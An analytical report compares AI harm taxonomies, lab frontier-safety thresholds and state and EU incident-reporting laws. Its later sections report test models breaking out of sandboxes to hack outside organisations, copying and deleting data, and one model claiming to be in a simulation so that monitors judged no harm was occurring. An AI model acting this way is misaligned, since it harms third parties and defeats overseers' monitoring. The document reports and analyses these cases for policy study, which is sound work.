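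| Kind of harm | AILuminate 1.0 | Llama Guard 3 Vision | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | One category | One category | Three, including intent and instructions |
| Harassment in general | No separate category | No separate category | Two, one of them for threats |
| Defamation, privacy and intellectual property | Three categories | Three categories | None |
| Legal, medical and financial advice | One category | One category | None |
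| Elections | Part of specialised advice | False information about voting | None |

Our campaign's messages fit none of these well. Llama Guard's election category covers false information about how, when or where to vote, which the messages don't contain. AILuminate treats elections as a subject for specialised advice, which poorly describes a request for persuasion. OpenAI's tool has no category for the request, although OpenAI's policy prohibits it.

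Adding a category called "political persuasion" would not solve the problem, because OpenAI's rule depends on how many messages the campaign sends and to whom, while these categories describe the text. A filter that blocked every persuasive sentence would also block permitted speech. To enforce the rule, OpenAI would need to look at patterns in how an account uses the model, or at the tools connected to it.

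Policy changes like this also affect statistics on violations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 per cent of conversations contained requests that violated its election rules. The company analysed 250,000 conversations, so if the rate applies to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations. The old ban on targeting was still in force at the time. A lower figure next year might mean only that Anthropic had stopped counting requests covered by that ban, as happened with Meta's figures after it narrowed its definition of hateful conduct.

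### Why the companies differ

Some differences between the policies follow from the companies' products. Stability AI, known for its image generator, was the only company in Zeng's sample to name non-consensual nudity as a separate concern. Eleven Labs, which makes synthetic voices, warns in its rules against tricking people into revealing their passwords.

A developer's policies also depend on its customers. OpenAI has many teenage users and bans material that promotes unhealthy dieting or dangerous challenges to minors. Developers that let anyone download their models can rarely see what users do with them. They still listed slightly more prohibitions on average than closed developers (24.5 against 20), perhaps because, as Klyman suggests, a ban places little burden on a company that can't enforce it.

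Other rules come from Chinese law. Baidu and DeepSeek prohibit content that subverts state power or damages state interests. Their policies covered more than 90 per cent of the risk categories in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. A company that doesn't operate in China has no legal reason to adopt these prohibitions, and many of its users would call them censorship.

Companies also tolerate different risks. OpenAI says its limits on campaigning are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. In 2025, Anthropic gave more weight to the legitimate political work that its ban was blocking. Both companies can point to real harms, since a permissive rule may help manipulative campaigns and a strict one may hinder small campaigns that can't afford writers.

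Finally, some rules protect the company. In Klyman's sample, 22 of the 30 developers restricted the use of their models to train or build competitors. OpenAI expanded its restriction in October 2026, arguing that a model trained on its outputs could acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards. That may be true, but the rule also shields OpenAI from competition, and the two purposes would be hard to separate in an industry-wide list of harms.

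A shared vocabulary could remove some of this variation. The companies in Zeng's study probably agreed on whether trolling is a form of harassment, and their lawyers simply chose different examples. But it would not reconcile Chinese and American law, or settle how much political persuasion a company should allow.

### Testing a filter on someone else's categories

Meta's first version of Llama Guard shows how much the choice of scheme affects a test. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, compared it with OpenAI's moderation tool on prompts that each company had labelled under its own categories. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 if a filter ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one:

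| Prompts labelled by | Llama Guard | OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI | 0.847 | 0.856 |

Each tool scored higher than the other on its own maker's labels. A buyer who saw only Meta's test would think Llama Guard was far better, while one who saw only OpenAI's would think the two were about equal. Comparing scores between rows is less reliable, because the measure depends on the share of harmful prompts in each test set and one set may be harder than the other.

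Part of the problem was that Llama Guard had not been given OpenAI's definitions. It scored 0.837 on OpenAI's prompts with its original categories, and 0.847 when the researchers put the names of OpenAI's categories in its instructions. Adding descriptions and examples raised the score to 0.872, slightly higher than that of OpenAI's own tool. Filters that accept new definitions this way can adapt to a different scheme without retraining, though someone still has to write the definitions.

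Researchers who combine training data from several schemes face a similar problem. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged the categories of nine datasets into 15. Translating the old labels directly produced mismatches and noise, so the researchers had three language models relabel everything. They also merged hate speech with discrimination because the two often occurred together. The merged label may work for screening chat messages, but it no longer separates a slur from a biased hiring decision, and the two need different rules.

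*Shieldstral* (2026) describes another filter and a test with 52 narrow categories, deliberately designed separately from the ones used in training. One broad training category for crime became three in the test, and some health categories had no direct equivalent. The aim was to find out whether the filter had learned to recognise harm or had only memorised its labels. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes failures harder to interpret, since the filter may mislabel content because it recognises harm poorly or because it has never seen the category.

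Comparisons between AI models need the same caution. If one developer reports that its model gave unsafe answers to 2 per cent of prompts in AILuminate, and another reports 4 per cent in AIR-Bench, readers cannot tell from these figures which model is safer. The prompts may differ in difficulty, and an answer that counts as unsafe in one test may not fit any category in the other. A fair comparison would give both models the same prompts and judge the answers under each scheme. If the ranking changed with the scheme, the change would be due to how the schemes define unsafe answers.

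### Does merging schemes reduce their number?

Researchers have responded to the variety of schemes by collecting and merging them. The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in 2024, gathered 777 risks from 43 published frameworks, and later updates added more. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports that the repository now organises risks into 24 subdomains. The paper's own taxonomy, based on Reddit posts, adds another 12 categories and 47 finer divisions because the posts described harms that expert lists tend to overlook, such as grief when a company shuts down an AI companion.

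Companies also respond to fragmentation by proposing new frameworks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes existing guidance as a "fragmented landscape" and offers Cisco's own framework as the remedy. The framework includes 25 categories of harmful content and 40 attack techniques. Cisco chose the seven dimensions in the report's comparison table, so it is unsurprising that its framework gets a "yes" on all of them and no rival gets more than one.

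Having so many schemes causes practical problems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that a lack of standards leads to duplicate safety tools that often don't work together, and makes tools slower and more expensive to deploy. But merging schemes reduces their number only if people stop using the old ones. None of the 24 policies behind AIR 2024 disappeared when Zeng and colleagues merged their categories, so the immediate result was one more scheme. MITRE had a better chance of replacing older schemes with CWE because it involved many interested organisations in the merger.

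A synthesis can still save work if it becomes a common point of reference, as the CVE list did for databases of software flaws. The MLCommons hazard list has made some progress toward this. Llama Guard builds on it, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* records which of its own categories match it, and the small filter with little self-harm data condenses the list's 12 hazards into a seven-category scheme. But two of those seven categories go beyond the standard, and different projects refer to versions with 12, 13 or 14 hazards. To compare results, users need to know which version each project used and which categories it added.

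### Values instead of longer lists

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, whereas a usage policy sets rules for customers. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

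OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, and much of the detail it removed concerned style. Eight days earlier, it had published the new usage policy, which makes several prohibitions more specific. Customers who could lose their accounts need to know in advance what is forbidden, and "care" is too vague for that.

Testing is harder to adapt to this change. Evaluators can check a firm prohibition by running a list of prompts and counting the violations. To check whether a model balanced human agency against harm, they have to judge individual answers, and reasonable people may disagree about them, as they do about hateful posts. A model could also follow its values well but score badly on a fixed test, for instance by answering a question where only a refusal counts as correct. Evaluators would then need to read the answer to tell whether the model or the test was at fault.

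## Risk categories and thresholds in the AI labs' own frameworks

A usage policy is little help if someone steals the model or the model itself causes harm, so AI labs also publish frontier safety frameworks. These describe the most dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and Google published its first in May 2024. OpenAI reworked its own in April 2025.

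Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites both rival labs' frameworks, along with publications by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The three labs' frameworks follow much the same steps, but they cover different abilities and set different thresholds.

### From a danger to a safeguard

Google's procedure for biological weapons shows how a framework works:

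1. Google chooses a domain of risk, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
2. It works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and defines the minimum ability the model would need. This is the capability threshold, which Google calls a "critical capability level".
3. It tests the model. An "alert threshold", set slightly lower, warns staff that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
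4. It applies safeguards. Some protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could strip out the model's refusals. Others, such as filters and identity checks, limit what customers can do with it.
5. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At a critical level, this requires a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

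A threshold combines a category, a severity grade and a decision rule. Unlike CVSS, a framework has no formula that turns test results into a level. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests kept changing.

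### Three frameworks side by side

The main thresholds come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's framework and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest version of its policy. "Misaligned" AI means AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Developer | Domain and level | What triggers it | What follows |
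|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Filters, vetted access, protection against theft |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Ability to stand in for rare experts | Similar protections across more uses, advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier | Published reports on abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
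| Anthropic | Automated research | Ability to replace its researchers, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical AI development, security research, outside review |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (tracked) | Material risk of "significant" harm | Safeguards and a risk assessment |
| Google | The same weapons (critical) | Additional expected harm at "severe" scale | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security |
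| Google | Cyberattacks (critical) | Enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | As above |
| Google | Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe harm | As above |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Google can't rule out that the model could undermine human control | Regular risk assessments, extra monitoring if needed |
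| Google | AI research (two critical levels) | A substantial acceleration of AI progress, or full automation of research teams | A safety case and the strongest security |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry (High) | Ability that could contribute to "severe harm" | Security controls, safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity (Critical) | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Stronger safeguards |

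The word "critical" can mislead anyone comparing these levels. In Google's framework it marks the first level at which severe harm becomes a concern, while in OpenAI's it is the higher of two levels, above "High".

The labs also choose different domains. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, though the company tests for them and has safeguards. Google groups nuclear and radiological weapons with biological ones. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons among its "research categories", areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. A lab may still address a risk for which it has no threshold, but no test result in that domain will automatically require it to act.

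Some of the safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry. For models that can automate AI research, both Anthropic and Google recommend roughly the fourth of the security levels devised by RAND, a US think tank, but neither promises to reach it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, notes that the old policy presented some of the company's current industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments.

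### One biological test, several possible levels

Anthropic's and Google's biological thresholds sound alike but ask different questions:

| | Anthropic, CB-1 | Anthropic, CB-2 | Google, critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
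| Kind of weapon | Known | New | Not specified |
| Compared with | Not specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | A world without generative AI |
| Scale of harm | Potentially "catastrophic" | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse | "Severe", with no figure |

Suppose a trial finds that a model raises an amateur's chance of making and releasing a known pathogen from 1 to 2 per cent, and suppose a successful attack would kill 5,000 people. These numbers are invented, but each lab would need to know the real ones.

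Google considers the additional expected harm, which depends on how many people try. The model would add 500 expected deaths with ten attempts (10 × 0.01 × 5,000) and 50 with one. Google can't determine from the trial which figure is right, and since its framework doesn't quantify "severe", an outsider can't tell whether either would count as severe. Google could reasonably place the model at its critical level or at its lower, tracked level.

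OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, so an attack that killed 5,000 people would qualify. The same attack might fall short of Anthropic's CB-1, because Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic would also have to decide whether a rise of one percentage point counts as "significant" help.

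The same trial result could therefore put a model at different levels at different labs, even if all three trusted it. Mapping the levels onto each other wouldn't solve this, because Anthropic's two levels differ mainly in the novelty of the weapon and the expertise the model replaces, while Google's differ in the scale of harm. A model that helps amateurs make a known but extremely deadly weapon could reach Google's upper level but only Anthropic's lower one.

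These decisions take a lot of judgement, as recent releases show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which summarises the company's tests before release, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts. That is a reasonable basis for classifying the model under Anthropic's framework, but it doesn't establish the expected harm, which Google's framework considers.

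Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the company held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Crossing CB-2 might change less than its place in the policy suggests. Anthropic's main planned response is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, and it has already released Opus 5.5 with "expanded biological safeguards". If these safeguards already provide most of the same protection, a mistaken judgement about CB-2 would do less damage.

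Safeguards can also vary for a single model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biological and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The decision rule therefore depends partly on who is using the model, as well as on the level, which describes what the model can do.

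### When OpenAI reached "Critical"

Labs also differ in how sure they must be before they act. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation.

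Placing a model above a capability threshold because "we cannot rule it out" takes much less evidence than doing so because "we believe the model has it". Anthropic was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2 but still classed it below the threshold. Two labs with equally ambiguous evidence could classify their models differently because one requires proof of danger and the other requires proof of safety. A common definition would not remove this difference unless it also specified the burden of proof.

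OpenAI defined the Critical level long before deciding how to respond to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the April 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified what it would do about Critical abilities.

The AI model Astra made the gap urgent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the model's abilities and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as signs of growing risk. It also described stronger security for the company's research environments and more monitoring of models' reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs and that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework.

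Google would probably put a model with Astra's abilities at its single critical level for cyberattacks. But it recommends only moderately strong protection for the weights of such models, because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from theft. OpenAI and Google could therefore agree on how dangerous a model is but disagree on how strongly to protect its weights.

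### Measuring automated AI research

The thresholds for AI research are even harder to apply, because they depend on how a model affects an entire company. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and the increase plausibly comes largely from automation.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a hypothetical normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, since research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power.

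Google has a similar pair of thresholds, but a model reaches its automation level only if it can do the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost. A model that could replace every researcher at four times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

In July 2026 Anthropic settled another ambiguity by saying that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, if the rate of progress would have fallen from 9x a year to 3x without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 9x, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though AI was making a dramatic difference. It argues that if other factors keep slowing progress, there may be no reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

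The argument is sound as a forecast, but it makes the threshold a poor description of the model. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then ended, the same model could cross the threshold without having become more capable. Google's acceleration level has the same weakness, since it compares progress with historical rates. Anthropic admits that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

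Outside testing helps only in part. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days and used five tasks to look for evidence that AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic called the findings consistent with its own conclusion. But METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The test is therefore useful evidence about the model's abilities, but not a second, independent decision about the level.

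### Persuasion: one risk in three places

In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. It planned to address the risk through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, such as covert influence operations. It has kept at least part of that approach, since its November 2026 usage policy still bans political campaigning.

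Five months later, Google did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The term covers the misuse of models to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests for it, including some with human participants.

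Google has kept manipulation as a risk category, but in the April 2026 version of its framework it calls research on the subject "nascent" and the threshold "exploratory", and warns that both the threshold and the assessment may change substantially. It also raised the recommended security for models that reach the threshold, as it did for biological and cyber risks, but did not add a lower, tracked level for manipulation.

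Anthropic has no persuasion threshold, but it tested how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of the model with reduced safety training did better than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports these results under the safety of AI agents, separately from the tests for its scaling policy, so a higher score would not by itself trigger stronger safeguards.

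The labs' focus on extreme harm may be one reason for the split. A manipulated election could do great damage to a country without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars, so it fits awkwardly into OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Google also requires the harm to be severe, but it sets no figure, so it has more room to include political damage.

The choice between a usage policy and a threshold affects when a company acts. OpenAI can enforce a campaigning ban by closing an account after it detects misuse. Google's threshold would require the company to assess the danger and prepare safeguards before releasing the model. A threshold also covers theft of the model, which a usage policy can't prevent.

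Still, the practical difference may be smaller than it looks from the lists. Google thinks harm from manipulation would happen relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so it advises against security measures that would substantially hinder innovation. A fair comparison of Google and OpenAI on persuasion would also have to include OpenAI's usage rules and how well it enforces them, because counting only the domains in each framework makes Google look stricter.

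### Safeguards that depend on competitors

How a lab treats a model can also depend on what other companies have released. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already available. If they are, Google reasons that another release probably adds little risk. It may apply similar reasoning to security.

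This is sensible for a single decision, because one company's safeguards do little good if a similarly dangerous model is available without them. But the first company to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards makes it easier for a second to justify doing the same, and then a third. Each may be right that it added little risk, even as the total risk keeps growing.

Anthropic also allows this kind of argument, but with more conditions. If it relies on the argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors' models, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

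Anthropic also worries that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It has therefore promised to delay a model capable of automating AI research only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

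### Experiment or convenience?

On a generous reading, these differences are useful because nobody yet knows which thresholds work, and labs can try several. Anthropic found that detailed lists of future safeguards were too rigid, and that a three-month testing schedule prioritized frequent tests over better ones. If a regulator had imposed Anthropic's first framework on every lab in 2023, the whole industry might have been stuck with those mistakes.

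A more suspicious reading is that a company that writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and interprets the results can choose a line that it won't have to cross. The direction of the changes offers some evidence. Anthropic's public record includes these:

| Date | Change | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to survive and copy itself no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards | Looser |
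| October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Stricter |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| May 2025 | One security standard no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Some of the company's commitments become recommendations to the industry | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | More open |
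| July 2026 | Research threshold excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown | Narrower |

The more recent changes to thresholds and safeguards lean towards flexibility, though the record is mixed. Anthropic gives reasons for its changes, such as its judgment that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks that the security standard was meant to address. Google, by contrast, strengthened its recommended protection against insiders in April 2026.

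The timing of Anthropic's revisions is harder to explain innocently. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its then-current threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and it has revised the research threshold twice since. This timing fits the suspicious reading, but it also fits honest revision, since a vague threshold causes little trouble until a model comes near it. Anthropic had already responded to the difficulty by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, even though it did not think the model had crossed the threshold.

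OpenAI's decision on Astra is better evidence that labs don't classify their models purely for convenience. The company declared that Astra had reached the highest level in its framework and accepted extra burdens as a result. If it had only wanted to avoid its own rules, it could have waited for clearer proof.

When a lab changes the wording of a threshold, it could judge each new model under both the old and new versions to make the two readings easier to tell apart. If the model falls below both, the revision made no difference to that release. If it crosses only the old one, the lab should explain why the stricter safeguards are no longer necessary. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so outsiders can see what changed, but they would need the detailed test results to work out whether the change allowed a model to be released without the stricter safeguards.

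## Legal definitions of AI risk and the reporting of incidents

The European Union and three American states now have laws that define severe AI risks and require companies to report certain incidents to a public authority. AI labs can't rewrite these laws the way they can rewrite their own thresholds when a model comes close to them.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice offers one way to fulfil them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may comply in another way. It also says that the duties began in August 2025 and that the European Commission would start enforcing them a year later. In the US, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and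 Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

### What counts as a severe risk

The EU column below comes from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The other column comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. New York's definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), repeat California's almost word for word, as do Illinois's.

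| | EU Code | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Listed dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model; a model evading control |
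| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Training run that brings a model under the rules | 10^25 operations (a presumption) | More than 10^26 operations |

The states' figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", but the states' definition covers only the listed kinds of conduct. If a model persuaded millions of people not to vote, that would fall outside all three laws, although the manipulation of large populations is one of the four risks named in the Code.

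The Code lets companies set the minimum themselves, but they must define and justify their own "risk tiers". They must also look beyond the four listed dangers for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. European officials can therefore ask companies about more dangers, but they have no numerical threshold to enforce.

The computing thresholds will need updating. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. In California, the Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It doesn't have to advise on the definitions of catastrophic risk or a reportable incident.

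### What companies must report, and when

The three state laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

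Only the fourth kind can occur without anyone being hurt or anything being damaged.

The Code sets its deadlines by the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights. The deadline is longer for a death than for a cybersecurity breach, perhaps because a breach may still be spreading.

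| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that signed the Code and provide models with systemic risk | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
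| Clock starts | On learning of the model's involvement | On discovering the incident | On confirming it or having reason to believe it occurred | On having reason to believe it occurred |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First anonymised annual report | None required | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

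New York's rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms that the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines remained in the signed law.

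When a reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose a company's engineers find logs on 1 March that give them good reason to believe an incident has occurred, but can't confirm it until 11 March. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 4 March. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reads California's law as covering only incidents that have definitely taken place. On that reading, the company would have until 26 March.

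The definitions matter even more. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a hospital's computers, and ten patients die. A company that had signed the Code would have to report the deaths within ten days, and the attack within five if it counted as a serious breach. None of the state categories clearly applies, because nobody tampered with the weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model, the model didn't deceive anyone, and ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe.

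### A break-in during a test

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how much the definitions leave out. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models under test had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission. In September it added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each time, the model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, so its targets were real. In one case the model copied user data and deleted records. Anthropic notified the affected parties and judged the behaviour reckless, but found no attempt to conceal it.

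Anthropic mentioned no deaths or injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion, so California's first three categories don't seem to apply. The fourth is harder to rule out. It requires that a model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer and that the incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The lack of concealment counts against deception. But when Anthropic later tested some of its monitors on the transcripts, they concluded that no real harm was occurring because one model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation. Anthropic also found weak evidence that such claims did not always match the model's internal state. Whether this amounts to deception under the law is a matter of judgement.

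In a similar case, OpenAI disclosed in July that models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that this attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, also ruled out three of the four categories of reportable incident and doubted that the last applied. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered the law. The public learned of them largely because the companies chose to disclose them.

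New York and Illinois would probably reach the same result, since they use the same four categories. Their shorter deadline would not matter, because nobody would have to report the event.

Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory would probably have had to report the break-in within five days, because the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and applies to a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. That is a judgement too, because the Code doesn't define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". The Code also differs from the AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident takes priority. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to reporting under the act, quotes the start of that definition: an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. Those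 harms are death or serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. They don't include cyberattacks as such. The guide doesn't cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it doesn't settle the matter.

If officials decided that the break-in only came close to being a serious incident, it would count as a "near miss" under the Code. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but they must include any relevant data on them when they report a serious incident.

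None of these deadlines would have required a quick report of the oldest case, which happened in January. Anthropic found it only in August, because an earlier search had missed some of the transcripts. Under all four schemes, the deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident or has grounds to suspect one, so a report seven months after the event could still be on time. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to look for incidents, including in police reports, the press and research papers.

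### Recording harm after the fact

Researchers and international bodies also record AI incidents, whether or not a law requires a report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news coverage, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out a framework for analysing such cases. The framework requires an analyst to identify who suffered, what the harm was, which AI system was involved and whether the harm is directly linked to that system. It also separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones, such as loss of privacy.

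The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, distinguishes an "incident", which leads to harm, from a "hazard", which could plausibly do so. Its list of harms closely resembles the AI Act's. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing a case, so that countries with different laws can compare records. AIAAIC, an independent project that collects AI incidents and controversies, has a taxonomy meant for the general public. Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) refined it by having volunteers test it on real cases.

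The table applies all these schemes to the case in which the model copied and deleted data. Entries marked "probably" or "unclear" are judgements on points the texts don't settle.

| Scheme | Does the event qualify? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, if the state treats it like the OpenAI case | Deceiving the developer |
| New York and Illinois, once in force | Probably not | Deceiving the developer |
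| EU Code | Probably | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| AI Act definition | Unclear | Serious harm to property |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Harm to property |
| CSET | Probably | Tangible if the deletion caused a loss, intangible if only privacy suffered |
| OECD | Probably an incident | Harm to property |
| AIAAIC | Probably | Financial and business harm |

Even schemes that include the event could count it differently. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, because one incident consisted of four runs against the same target. An editor could create one entry for the shared cause, four for the incidents or seven for the runs. The CVE board still faces a similar question about software flaws.

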